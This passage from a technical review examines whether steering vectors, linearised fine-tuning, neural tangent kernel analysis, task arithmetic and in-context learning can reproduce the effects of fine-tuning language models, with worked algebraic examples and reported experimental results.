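The scores also don't confirm that the linear formulas hold for changes of this size. On Winogrande, linear adapters did about as well as nonlinear ones in Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, which Adila and colleagues count as support for the first-order analysis. But the analysis applies only when the change to h is small, and an adapter that is linear in h can still change h a lot.

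### Turning a finished weight change into vectors

A more direct test starts from a weight change that fine-tuning has already produced. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, trained LoRA updates for three styles of answer: elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language. They multiply an update by a number s, so that s = 0 gives the base model and s = 1 the fine-tuned one, and expand an activation around s = 0:

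h(x, s) = h(x, 0) + s · ∂h/∂s (x, 0) + remainder

The remainder is at most s²/2 times a bound on how fast the derivative changes with s. The derivative also depends on the prompt x, so Kunda and colleagues average it over many prompts to get a fixed steering vector. That vector can fail because the activation changes nonlinearly as s goes from 0 to 1, or because the derivative varies too much between prompts.

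With the LoRA updates in the weights, a classifier found the intended styles in 89% of cases for a Qwen model, 77% for a Mistral model and 69% for a Gemma model, averaged over all combinations of the three styles. With the same updates converted into vectors at every layer, the rates fell to 76%, 33% and 34%. On Mistral, the rate for bullet points fell from 91% to 64%, while the rate for analogies fell from 77.5% to 0.3%. On Gemma, the rate for analogies fell from 62.3% to 0.3%. An analogy has to fit the question, which may be why a fixed vector fails to produce one.

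The converted vectors still beat the standard method, which uses a difference of means. At a single layer, they produced the intended style 43% of the time across the three models, compared with 27% for the standard method. The linear term evidently contains information about what fine-tuning did, even where it misses most of the effect.

### Estimating a single gradient step

*COLD-Steer* (Sharma and Trivedi, 2026) also estimates the effect of fine-tuning without doing it. It calculates how one gradient step on a few examples would change an activation, then adds that change without altering the steered model's weights.

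Let Z(x; θ) be the activation for prompt x in a model with weights θ, and let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss on example i with respect to the weights. One step on N examples with learning rate η gives

θ′ = θ − (η/N) Σᵢ gᵢ

Let J(x) be the matrix of derivatives of Z(x; θ) with respect to every weight. Then, with an error of order η², the activation moves by

ΔZ(x) ≈ −(η/N) J(x) Σᵢ gᵢ

Weights that come before Z affect the loss only through the activations, and later weights don't affect Z at all. Writing dᵢ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation on example i, the chain rule gives J(xᵢ)ᵀdᵢ for the part of gᵢ that matters, so

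ΔZ(x) ≈ −(η/N) Σᵢ J(x)J(xᵢ)ᵀ dᵢ

The product J(x)J(xᵢ)ᵀ is the neural tangent kernel, which determines how far a training step on example i moves the activation on prompt x.

Calculating this kernel for every new prompt would be slow, so one version of COLD-Steer replaces it with the number 1. The result, −(η/N) Σᵢ dᵢ, is the same for every prompt, so it is a steering vector. Sharma and Trivedi justify this by arguing that examples of one behaviour should have similar gradients if the model represents the behaviour as a direction. Their argument supports similarity among the examples, but the approximation also requires the new prompt to resemble them.

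Suppose the model has one weight, w = 1, and an activation Z = wx. On a training example with x = 1, let the gradient of the loss with respect to Z be d = −1, so the loss falls as Z rises. A gradient step with learning rate η = 0.1 raises w to 1.1. This raises the activation by 0.3 on an input of 3 and lowers it by 0.3 on an input of −3. The unit kernel instead adds 0.1 to the activation on both inputs.

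The other version avoids the kernel by using finite differences:

ΔZ(x) ≈ −(η/(εN)) [Z(x; θ + ε Σᵢ gᵢ) − Z(x; θ)]

with ε = 10⁻⁶. For each prompt, it runs the model once with its own weights and once with very slightly altered weights, and magnifies the difference. This is the activation displacement again, for a model that has barely moved. It adapts to the prompt, but it requires storing a gradient that can be as large as the model. When Sharma and Trivedi kept only about 5 million of some 3 billion entries, accuracy on one task fell from 72% to 64%, below the unsteered model's 68%.

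### Difference of means as a special case

The usual difference-of-means vector also fits into this scheme. Let aᵢ be the activation for the wanted answer to prompt i and bᵢ the activation for the unwanted one, and choose the loss

Lᵢ = −‖aᵢ − bᵢ‖²

which falls as the two move apart. Its gradient with respect to aᵢ is −2(aᵢ − bᵢ). With a unit kernel, a gradient step therefore adds

(2η/N) Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)

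which is the difference of means times a constant.

This derivation assumes that every example moves every prompt's activation equally. It also has to treat bᵢ as fixed. The gradient with respect to bᵢ is +2(aᵢ − bᵢ), so if the step acted through both activations, a unit kernel would make the two contributions cancel. A more important limitation is that the loss only pushes activations apart and doesn't involve the model's output, whereas developers fine-tune a model to make wanted answers more probable. The result therefore links difference of means to gradient descent, but not to the fine-tuning that developers would normally do on the same examples.

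### How well the estimate steers

Sharma and Trivedi tested seven behaviours, including refusal, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), using questions with two possible answers. They used 50 examples per behaviour and chose the layer and strength on validation data. When each example included both answers, the finite-difference version made Llama-2-7B-chat favour the wanted answer 84% of the time on average. The model favoured it 62% of the time without steering, 72% with difference of means and 69% with a trained vector. On Qwen2.5-7B, the finite-difference version raised the average from 49% without steering to 93%. In one case it had the opposite of the intended effect, lowering Llama's preference for immediate rewards from 76% to 60% when the aim was to raise it. The unit-kernel version had almost no effect, and on Qwen it changed none of the seven scores.

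Steering that worked on multiple-choice questions didn't always work on free text. With finite-difference steering, Qwen chose the corrigible answer, the one more accepting of human correction, 98% of the time instead of 38%. But when Qwen wrote its own answers, a judge's score for their corrigibility fell from 6.5 to 2.3 out of 10. Sharma and Trivedi suggest that written answers would work better as examples than the multiple-choice ones they used.

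The ranking of the two versions reversed on OpinionsQA, where the aim was to match how different groups of Americans answer opinion polls. For Democrats, the unit-kernel version reduced the divergence between the model's answers and the group's from 2.45 to 1.00, while the finite-difference version reduced it only to 2.33. By another measure of distance, the finite-difference version was worse than no steering for all eight groups. A smaller ε didn't help, and Sharma and Trivedi leave the cause open.

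COLD-Steer's cruder approximation of a gradient step steers clearly better than its finer one, which would be surprising if the method worked because it imitates that step. The experiments measure how well the estimate steers but not how accurate it is, because the baselines don't include a model updated with that gradient step.

### What one step leaves out

Even a perfect estimate of one step would leave out most of a training run. Fine-tuning often takes hundreds or thousands of steps, and each gradient depends on the weights that the earlier steps produced. Write g for the gradient at the start and H for the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, its curvature. Two steps of gradient descent change the weights by approximately

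−ηg − η(g − ηHg) = −2ηg + η²Hg

After k steps, the correction is about η²Hg · k(k − 1)/2, which grows roughly with the square of k. If the loss is a parabola and each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance to the minimum, 30 steps cover 96% of the starting distance, while one step magnified 30 times would cover three times that distance.

The error is smaller if the gradient keeps pointing in the same direction. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues, 2025) found that it largely did in image models. Over the first five passes through the data, gradients had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with those of the first pass. Combining models by adding up their weight changes also worked about as well after one pass as after full training. But at a cosine of 0.8, 36% of a gradient's squared length is still perpendicular to the first-pass gradient, and one pass ordinarily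 consists of many steps.

Zhou and colleagues' theory covers plain gradient descent on the whole dataset at once. Most fine-tuning uses Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step separately, so even its first step generally points in a different direction from the gradient.

Some evidence from language models suggests that the relevant direction takes time to develop. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) follows student models as they train on number sequences from a teacher whose system prompt gives it some trait. The students' activations shifted towards the teacher's steering vector for that trait, and the alignment increased steadily over the first 1,000 steps. The alignment stayed at about 0.1 when the numbers came from a teacher with a neutral prompt.

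## Is fine-tuning linear enough for these approximations?

COLD-Steer and the converted LoRA vectors of Kunda and colleagues both extrapolate linearly from the base model. Their accuracy depends on how far fine-tuning moves the weights and how nonlinearly the model responds to that change.

### The linearised model

Take a model with two weights, f(x) = abx, and start from a = b = 1. Raising either weight by a small amount δ adds δx to the output, so the linear prediction for raising both is 2δx. The true change is

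(1 + δ)²x − x = 2δx + δ²x

If δ is 0.01, the output changes by 0.0201x and the linear prediction is 0.02x. If δ is 1, the output changes by 3x and the linear prediction is only 2x. The difference is δ²x, which appears because the effect of changing each weight depends on the other weight.

For a network with base weights θ₀ and a weight change Δθ, the linearised model is

f_lin(x) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · Δθ

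where the gradient ∇f lists how fast the output responds to each weight. The formula is linear in the weight change but not in the input, since the gradient can depend on x in complicated ways. Researchers use it in two ways. Post-hoc linearisation inserts the Δθ from an ordinary fine-tuning run, to test whether the run was linear. Linearised fine-tuning trains Δθ inside the formula, so the result is linear by construction.

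Suppose training minimises half the squared error on examples (xᵢ, yᵢ). One gradient step with learning rate η then changes the linearised model's output on x by

−η Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ) (f_lin(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

k(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

Here k is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), this time for the model's output rather than the activations that COLD-Steer changes. The kernel is constant in the linearised model, and training reduces to kernel regression, an older and much better understood method. In a real network, the kernel changes with the weights. For example, if f = abx, the kernel is (a² + b²)xx′, which grows from 2xx′ to 8xx′ when both weights go from 1 to 2.

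The kernel stays nearly constant and the linearised model stays accurate in the lazy regime, while the kernel changes in the feature-learning regime. The word "feature" fits because the gradient for the last layer's weights is the vector of activations that enters that layer.

### How scale and width decide the regime

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced the kernel and proved that it stays constant throughout training in fully connected networks of infinite width. A wide version of the two-weight model shows why:

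f(x) = (1/√n) Σᵢ aᵢbᵢx

Suppose each of the 2n weights starts at 1 or −1 at random, and training moves each by 1/√n in the helpful direction. Each move adds x/n to the output, so together they add 2x at any width. The nonlinear part, which comes from products of two moves, adds at most x/√n. With n = 10,000, each weight moves by 0.01 and the nonlinear part is at most 0.01x.

If the formula divides by n instead of √n, each weight has to move by about 1 to produce the same 2x, and the kernel changes no matter how wide the network is. So width makes a network lazy only with a particular scaling. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, extended the point to essentially any model with adjustable parameters, which trains lazily if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large enough factor. Take F(x) = α(ab − 1)x, which starts at zero, and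 train it to output 3x. With α = 1, both weights must rise to 2, and the linear prediction is 2x. With α = 100, they need to rise only to about 1.015, and the prediction is 2.98x.

The activation vector can still change during "lazy" training, even when each activation barely moves. If n activations each move by 1/√n, the change in the whole vector has length 1 at any width. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, found that in very wide networks the change in each hidden neuron vanished, but the combined change did not. They suggest that the division into lazy and feature-learning regimes may be too simple.

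Pretraining also influences the regime, because fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) analyses this effect in diagonal linear networks, which are roughly many copies of abx side by side, with one pair of copies for each input coordinate. The size of the weights before pretraining, and their relative size in the two layers, affect whether fine-tuning later learns features and how much it reuses the old ones. There is a trade-off between learning features and reusing old ones, but smaller initial weights in the earlier layer allow some of both. The same settings also affected generalisation in image networks and in small transformers trained on modular arithmetic. Two runs with identical fine-tuning settings could therefore fall in different regimes if their base models were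 initialised or pretrained differently.

### Linear in the weights, but not constant across inputs

A steering vector can fail even when fine-tuning is lazy, meaning that its effect is nearly linear in the weight changes. In f = abx, raising both weights slightly has an almost linear effect, but it raises the output at x = 3 and lowers it at x = −3. For a fixed vector to work, the effects on different inputs must also share a direction and a rough size.

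A steering vector can match fine-tuning even when training is not lazy, that is, when the model's output does not change approximately linearly with its weights. Suppose f(x) = x + cd, and training raises both c and d from 1 to 2. A linear approximation around the initial weights predicts that the output rises by 2, but it rises by 3, and the tangent kernel quadruples. Adding the constant 3 to the original output still reproduces the trained model on every input.

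Linearity makes it possible to compute the effect of fine-tuning in advance from the base model. Without it, one may have to fine-tune the model first and then measure its activation displacement, as Cao and colleagues did with insecure code.

### Small classification tasks

In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested for lazy training in RoBERTa-base, a model of 125 million weights that fills in missing words. They fine-tuned it on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label. They define kernel behaviour as training in which each step changes the output about as much as the gradient predicts and the gradient stays close to what it was before training.

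The prompt was important. The standard way to fine-tune such a model for classification is to put a new classifier on top. The alternative is to append something like "It was ___" to a review and compare the scores for "great" and "terrible", which turns the task into the one the model was pretrained on. Without a prompt, kernel regression fell up to 16 percentage points short of fine-tuning, on tasks where the gap with a prompt was only 3 points. Malladi and colleagues' theory gives a reason. If the pretrained model nearly solves the task already, its errors are small and need only small weight changes to correct. Their theorem assumes an infinitely wide model that solves the task perfectly.

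With prompts, kernel regression did about as well as fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks, and 8 of these consistently showed kernel behaviour. On a sentiment task with 16 examples per label, kernel regression scored 88.3% and fine-tuning scored 89.0%. On a task of sorting questions by type, where the prompt was just a colon, kernel regression scored 56.0% and fine-tuning scored 80.3%.

The thresholds behind the count of 8 are loose. A task passed the linearity test if the linearised model achieved half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and it passed the fixed-gradient test if the kernel's entries changed by less than twice their own size on average. Malladi and colleagues chose these cut-offs by hand and urge readers to look at the underlying data. A good kernel score also doesn't establish how fine-tuning works. Kernel regression solved the news-topic task, for example, but the best run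 with the Adam optimiser used a larger learning rate and did not show kernel behaviour.

*Helpful or Harmful Data?* (2024) extended the comparison to training sets of up to 1,000 examples and found a correlation of 0.97 between the two methods' test performance across set sizes. Performance tends to rise with more data under either method, so the correlation would be high even if the methods learned different functions. The small gap between the two performance curves is better evidence that they learn similar ones.

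### Staying close to the base weights

Fine-tuning can be made lazier by adding a penalty for leaving the base weights, (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖². Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, bound how far a model with this penalty can get from its linearised counterpart. Let R be the size of the base model's error on the training data, L a limit on how fast the outputs can change with the weights, and L′ the corresponding limit for the gradients. After training for time t, the weights have moved by at most

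2LR (1 − e^(−λt)) / λ

and the outputs of the real and linearised models differ by at most

2L²R (4L′R/λ + 1) (t − (1 − e^(−λt))/λ)

The penalty keeps the first bound from exceeding 2LR/λ, whereas without it the bound would keep growing with t. The second bound still grows roughly in proportion to t in a long run. A stronger penalty can lower the constant of proportionality, but not below 2L²R. The theorem therefore guarantees a small gap only for a limited time. It also assumes squared error and plain gradient descent.

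Rahimi Afzal and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with LoRA, using cross-entropy loss and the AdamW optimiser. They measured the gap with the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give identical probabilities. On CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical, a penalty of λ = 10 reduced the divergence from 0.21 to 0.14 and left accuracy at about 80%. With λ = 50, accuracy fell to 75%.

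On SST-2, a sentiment test, the same penalty of 10 reduced the distance the weights moved from 2.52 to 0.34 (87%), but reduced the divergence only from 0.54 to 0.43 (20%). A divergence of 0.54 results when one model gives an answer a probability of 100% and the other gives it 58%. A weak penalty of 0.1 made the divergence slightly larger than it was with no penalty. Keeping the weights near their starting point evidently doesn't guarantee that the model behaves linearly, and these results are hard to reconcile with the paper's title.

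### Adding and subtracting weight changes

Linearity would also explain why task arithmetic works. A weight task vector is the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights. Adding the vectors for several tasks to the base model gives a model that can do all of them fairly well, and subtracting one makes the model worse at that task. If outputs were linear in the weights, the effects of these vectors would add up. Contrastive weight steering uses the same arithmetic to change a model's behaviour.

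Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested this explanation on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They fine-tuned it on eight image tasks, such as recognising cars, traffic signs and handwritten digits. Post-hoc linearisation reduced accuracy substantially on single tasks, so fine-tuning had not been linear. They then compared three ways of doing the arithmetic. For the smallest of their three models, the averages in per cent were:

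| | Accuracy after adding all eight vectors | Share of single-task accuracy kept | Accuracy on a task after subtracting its vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48.4 | – | 48.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.4 | 76.5 | 24.0 |
| Post-hoc linearisation | 57.1 | 81.9 | 14.8 |
| Linearised fine-tuning | 76.5 | 85.4 | 10.9 |

For subtraction, a lower score means the model forgot more. The subtraction's strength was limited so that the model kept 95% of its accuracy on ImageNet, a general image test.

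The drop from 71.4% to 57.1% shows that task arithmetic makes use of the nonlinear part of the model. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues argue that what it really requires is weight disentanglement, meaning that each task vector changes the model's output only on its own task's inputs:

f(x; θ₀ + Σₜ αₜτₜ) = Σₜ gₜ(x; αₜτₜ) + g₀(x)

Here τₜ is the vector for task t and αₜ is its strength. The function gₜ is zero outside the inputs of task t, and g₀ is zero on all the tasks' inputs.

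Disentanglement doesn't require linearity. Let f = abx₁ + cdx₂, where one task's inputs have x₂ = 0 and the other's have x₁ = 0. A task vector that changes a and b can't interfere with one that changes c and d, even though each has a nonlinear effect on its own task.

Linearised fine-tuning, also called training in the tangent space, removes one source of interference, the interaction between vectors. In f = abx, with a and b both starting at 1, suppose one vector raises a by 1 and another raises b by 1. Each alone adds x to the output, but together they add 3x, compared with 2x in the linearised model. One vector can still affect another task's inputs directly. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated the experiment from random weights, linearised fine-tuning reached 28% accuracy on single tasks but only 4% after adding the vectors. They conclude that disentanglement comes from pretraining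 and that linearisation strengthens it.

Linearised fine-tuning is less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on individual tasks. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found the loss small in most cases, but Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Watch Where You Linearize*, measured average accuracy over six tasks at 87.5% for linearised fine-tuning and 93.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. Linearised models also take a constant factor more compute to train and run, because each output requires a derivative as well as a normal forward pass. Their advantage in task arithmetic shrank with model size, from 5.1 points on the smallest model to 3.4 on the largest.

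More recent methods try to achieve disentanglement without linearising the network. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) adds a training penalty that pushes weight vectors towards right angles with each other, and reports gains for several kinds of task arithmetic. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (Porrello et al., 2026) uses an estimate of the model's curvature and needs no data from the other tasks.

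### How early the gradient turns

Hidekel and Raviv studied a narrower question in CLIP models. They added a fifth of the weight task vector for task B to a model fine-tuned on task A, and measured how well a derivative predicted the change in the model's outputs on task A. The predicted and actual changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 when the derivative was computed at the fine-tuned model, but only 0.12 when it was computed at the base model, which means their directions were almost unrelated.

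The network was close to linear around the fine-tuned weights, but the gradients there differed from those of the base model. During fine-tuning, the predicted change kept nearly the same length but typically rotated by more than 45° within about 20 steps. It had almost stopped turning by step 50 of 2,000, when the weights had covered only a fifth of their final distance.

Hidekel and Raviv also took the derivative at points as far from the fine-tuned model as the base model is, but in random directions. The similarity was still 0.945, so distance did not cause the drop. The similarity fell when they moved back along the task vector that training had produced. In a network with very many weights, most directions have little effect on any given behaviour, while training selects directions that affect it.

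Gradients can change a lot even when the weights move little, if the weights move in the directions that matter. This weakens a common argument for laziness, which relies on small weight movement. For example, *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (Kowsher and Chen, 2026) bases an analysis of fine-tuning on the NTK and justifies this partly by the small movement of the weights in LLaMA-3-8B, which averaged under 0.011 in every group of parameters.

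They also measured the NTK's effective rank (its total size divided by its largest eigenvalue), which bears on whether a fixed vector could work. For a single token position, it was between 1.5 and 5.2. At 1.5, one direction accounts for two thirds of the total. Gradients on different inputs then lie largely along one line, but they could still point in opposite directions, as they do for f = abx at x = 3 and x = −3.

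Language models kept more of the base model's gradient than image models did. In Hidekel and Raviv's pilot tests with LoRA, the derivative at the base model had a similarity of 0.53 to 0.54 with the actual change in Pythia-1.4B and 0.23 to 0.68 in the smaller Pythia-410M. The similarity was only 0.11 in RoBERTa-base, the model Malladi and colleagues had studied. Malladi and colleagues used few examples and carefully chosen prompts, so both results could be right.

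COLD-Steer and the method of Kunda and colleagues both take derivatives at the base model. Hidekel and Raviv's tests involve a second task's vector, so they don't directly measure the error of these two methods, but they suggest that using derivatives at two points could reduce it. For complete merges of several image models, one derivative at the fine-tuned model predicted the change with a similarity of 0.67 to 0.79, while derivatives at two points along the path raised this to between 0.96 and 0.99.

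### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning for sentiment classification changes a language model only slightly. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested much larger changes, using six published models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Two were trained with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate given answers. The other four were trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model writes its own answers and an automatic check rewards the correct ones.

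Nguyen and colleagues linearised each model after training and measured the KL divergence between the model and its linearised version. The divergence was 12.7 and 17.9 for the two supervised models and between 0.04 and 0.13 for the others. The fairest comparison is between two models trained from Qwen3-8B, where supervised fine-tuning gave 17.9 and reinforcement learning gave 0.04. Linearisation fails for these supervised runs, which taught the models to write long chains of reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues cite Malladi's and Rahimi Afzal's papers as evidence that supervised fine-tuning is nearly lazy, but those papers studied far smaller changes.

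The low divergences for reinforcement learning are harder to interpret. If training hardly changed a model's predictions, even the base model would have a low divergence from the trained model. Judging the figures requires the base model's divergence as a baseline, which the main comparison leaves out.

Measurements inside the models provide better support. The main directions of variation in the activations rotated much less under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the NTK on 256 examples barely changed under reinforcement learning but changed substantially under supervised fine-tuning. The share of weights that training left untouched separates the methods less clearly. It was 70% in one supervised model but only 46% and 54% in two others.

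Even with reinforcement learning, the linear approximation began to break down when Nguyen and colleagues trained on hard maths problems for up to 2,048 steps. The model gradually solved more problems that the base model couldn't, but got worse at easy ones. A substitute that relies on linearity may therefore work best when reinforcement learning has taught the model least.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, report a different kind of linearity, over training time. They fitted a straight line to each weight's values during training. The typical R² (the share of variance explained) was about 0.8 for reinforcement learning and 0.4 for supervised fine-tuning. The log-probabilities of individual tokens also changed almost linearly under reinforcement learning.

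The weights and the output can both follow nearly straight paths over time even when the output isn't linear in the weight change. For example, suppose f = abx, and a and b both rise steadily from 1 to 2. A line fitted to the output over time has an R² of 0.99, but extrapolating from the derivative at the start gives a rise of 2x, while the actual rise is 3x.

Wang and colleagues attribute the straight paths to noise. A reward for the final answer gives little information about which tokens were good, so only the most frequent patterns remain after averaging, and these push the weights in a constant direction. Adding noise to supervised fine-tuning raised the median R² from 0.43 to as much as 0.58, which supports this explanation. The straight paths also persisted with a tenfold higher learning rate and with plain gradient descent instead of AdamW. Their theorem, however, assumes lazy training,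 so it can't be evidence that training is lazy.

The paths that weights follow during fine-tuning are straight enough to be useful. Extending the line through the weights at steps 0 and 300 kept improving scores on competition maths problems until the equivalent of about step 900, after which the scores fell.

Wang and colleagues also broke down the change in a single layer's output, which is more relevant to steering. If the layer computes Wx, and training changes W by ΔW and the incoming activation x by Δx, the output changes by

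ΔW x + W Δx + ΔW Δx

In the layer they examined, W Δx was by far the largest term. The layer's output changed mainly because its input from earlier layers had changed, and much less because its own weights had. A steering vector acts through the same term, since it changes x but not W.

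## Is reading a prompt equivalent to updating the weights?

A prompt doesn't change the weights, but several papers argue that a transformer reading examples in its prompt is in effect training on them. One is *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022).

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) point out in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* that "gradient descent" has two meanings in this debate. In some papers, the claim is that the transformer simulates training a small separate model, such as a straight line fitted to the examples. In others, it is that reading the examples has the same effect as fine-tuning the transformer itself. Only the second claim would make a prompt a substitute for fine-tuning.

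### One attention layer as one gradient step

Von Oswald and colleagues make the first claim. Their prompt contains N examples, each a vector xᵢ with a number yᵢ, followed by a query x whose y is missing. Suppose we fit a linear model, y = w·x, by gradient descent on half the average squared error. One step from w = 0 with learning rate η gives

w = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ

so the prediction for the query is

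w·x = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·x)

Each example contributes its answer yᵢ, multiplied by the inner product of xᵢ with the query. Attention computes sums of this kind. The weight on each earlier token's value vᵢ (V hᵢ in the earlier notation) depends on the inner product kᵢ·q, where the key kᵢ comes from that token and the query vector q from the current one. Ordinary attention applies softmax to these inner products, but linear attention uses them directly:

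output = Σᵢ (kᵢ·q)vᵢ

If each token holds xᵢ and yᵢ side by side, the layer's weights can select xᵢ as the key, yᵢ as the value and x as the query, and multiply the result by η/N. The output then exactly equals the prediction after one gradient step.

For example, the points (1, 2) and (2, 4) lie on the line y = 2x. With η = 0.2, one gradient step moves w from 0 to 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1, so the prediction for x = 3 is 3. Attention multiplies the values 2 and 4 by the inner products 3 and 6, which also gives 0.1 × (6 + 24) = 3. The layer also subtracts the new predictions from the examples' y entries, leaving errors of 1 and 2. A second layer with the same weights can use these errors to take another step, which raises w to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5, closer to the correct answer of 6.

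The examples produce the same w whatever the query is, so in this case the prompt acts like a reusable weight update. But w belongs to the small linear model, which exists only in the activations. The argument doesn't imply that fine-tuning the transformer's own weights on the same examples would have the same result.

### What the construction assumes

The construction leaves out softmax and puts each input x in the same token as its answer y, whereas ordinary text would spread them over separate tokens. The query token must not supply its own key and value unless w starts at zero. The layer's weights must also keep x and y separate and include the learning rate.

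Von Oswald and colleagues tested whether training finds such weights by training transformers on sequences of ten examples, with a new random linear function for each sequence. A single layer of linear attention learned the constructed weights, apart from a rescaling that doesn't affect the output. Averaging the trained and constructed weights produced a layer with the same error as either original. The trained layer and gradient descent also got worse in the same way when the inputs were larger than in training.

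The match was less simple in other models. Transformers with two or five layers performed better than the same number of plain gradient descent steps, and matched a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step. When x and y were in separate tokens, two layers matched only one gradient step, apparently because the first layer copied each y next to its x. A single layer with one softmax head couldn't match gradient descent, although two such heads can approximately cancel the error that softmax introduces.

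Even one layer of linear attention can also be described as kernel smoothing, a much older statistical method. The sum Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·x) weights each known answer yᵢ by the similarity between its input xᵢ and the query x. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that kernel smoothing fits only a single layer, while gradient descent also explains how several layers improve a prediction step by step.

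Akyürek and colleagues published a different construction in 2022. According to von Oswald and colleagues, it needs several layers in sequence, including MLPs, to perform a single gradient step, and it isn't clear that training would find the required weights. In the same year, Dai and colleagues made the second, stronger claim, that GPT-style language models implicitly fine-tune themselves on the examples in their prompts. Their algebra also relied on linear attention, but they supported the claim by comparing activations in real models.

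### The token-patch

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) drops most of these assumptions. Its result holds for softmax attention and any prompt, and it concerns the transformer's own weights. But the weight change depends on the query.

Consider one block without a skip connection. Let z be the attention layer's output at the query token when the context is missing, and z_C the output when the context is there. The MLP begins by multiplying this vector by a matrix W. A weight change ΔW can replace the context if

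(W + ΔW)z = Wz_C

or equivalently

ΔW z = W(z_C − z)

The rest of the MLP then receives exactly what it would have received with the context. Many matrices satisfy this matching equation, because it only specifies what ΔW does to one vector. The smallest of them, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is

ΔW = W(z_C − z)zᵀ / ‖z‖²

Multiplying this update by z on the right gives W(z_C − z), as required, because zᵀz = ‖z‖². It is the smallest solution because the equation fixes each row's inner product with z, and the shortest row with a given inner product is a multiple of z. The formula works whenever z isn't zero. This update is called the token-patch, and it has the form of a rank-1 LoRA update.

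Let W be the identity matrix, and suppose attention gives (1, 0) without the context and (1, 2) with it. The difference is (0, 2), so

ΔW = (0, 2)ᵀ(1, 0) / 1

This matrix has a single nonzero entry, which writes twice the first coordinate into the second. It turns (1, 0) into (1, 2), as the context did.

If we keep the same patch and the new query's attention output is (0, 1), the patch adds nothing, because the first coordinate is zero. If the output is (3, 0), the patch adds 6 to the second coordinate. These amounts don't depend on what the context would have done to the new queries. If the context adds 2 to the second coordinate for every query, the patch is off by 2 on the first new query and by 4 on the second, and a fixed steering vector would have been the right substitute. If the context instead adds twice the first coordinate to the second, the patch is right for every query. We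 can't tell from the original query alone which of these the context does.

The token-patch is therefore a pointwise match. It is exact for the query used to calculate it and need not hold for any other. It also resembles the activation displacement in that one has to run the model with the context to find the change that replaces the context. Dherin and colleagues call the update "implicit" because the model never computes it. (They also fit one static patch to many queries, but that patch is only approximate.)

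A skip connection requires a second correction. It also carries the context's effect on z around the MLP, where changing W has no effect, so Dherin and colleagues add z_C − z to the bias at the end of the block. The context's effect is then reproduced by a rank-1 weight change plus an added vector, both computed for a single query.

The result holds for any weights, even the random ones a model has before training. It also holds for recurrent networks and any other layer that can take a context. An untrained transformer therefore has token-patches, but it can't learn a task from examples in its prompt, so something more specific must explain why trained models can.

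### Any sequence of updates is gradient descent on some loss

If we add the context one token at a time and calculate the patch after each token, we get a sequence of weight matrices W₀, W₁, …, Wₙ. Dherin and colleagues show that each change in this sequence is a gradient step. They also remark that the same is true of any sequence of additive updates. Let Gᵢ be the change from Wᵢ to Wᵢ₊₁, and choose the loss

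Lᵢ(W) = −trace(GᵢᵀW) / η

The trace multiplies each entry of Gᵢ by the matching entry of W and adds the products. The gradient of this loss is −Gᵢ/η, so a step with learning rate η adds exactly Gᵢ to W. By this standard, the sequence 3, 5, 4 is also gradient descent with a learning rate of 1, first on the loss −2w and then on the loss w. The loss changes at every step, and we can only write it down once we know the step.

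The result still has some content because the patches aren't arbitrary. Each change is proportional to how much the new token shifts the attention output for this query (after multiplication by W), so a token that doesn't shift the output leaves the weights unchanged. With linear attention and suitable weights, the changes also come from a familiar loss, the squared error on the examples, and together amount to one gradient step for the small linear model, as in von Oswald's construction. They amount to one step rather than n successive ones because every patch starts from the original weights, so each example's gradient is computed without the updates from earlier examples.

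For softmax attention, the evidence that the patches resemble learning is experimental. Dherin and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to do linear regression in context, with two-dimensional inputs. They calculated the patch for a growing number of examples and, separately, fine-tuned the same MLP matrix on those examples one at a time. The test error fell similarly under both methods, and the two weight changes stayed closely aligned.

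This is better evidence than the algebra, because the matching equation doesn't require a patch to resemble a fine-tuning update. But the model was tiny and had been trained only on the kind of task used in the test. A language model trained on ordinary text may not show the same alignment.

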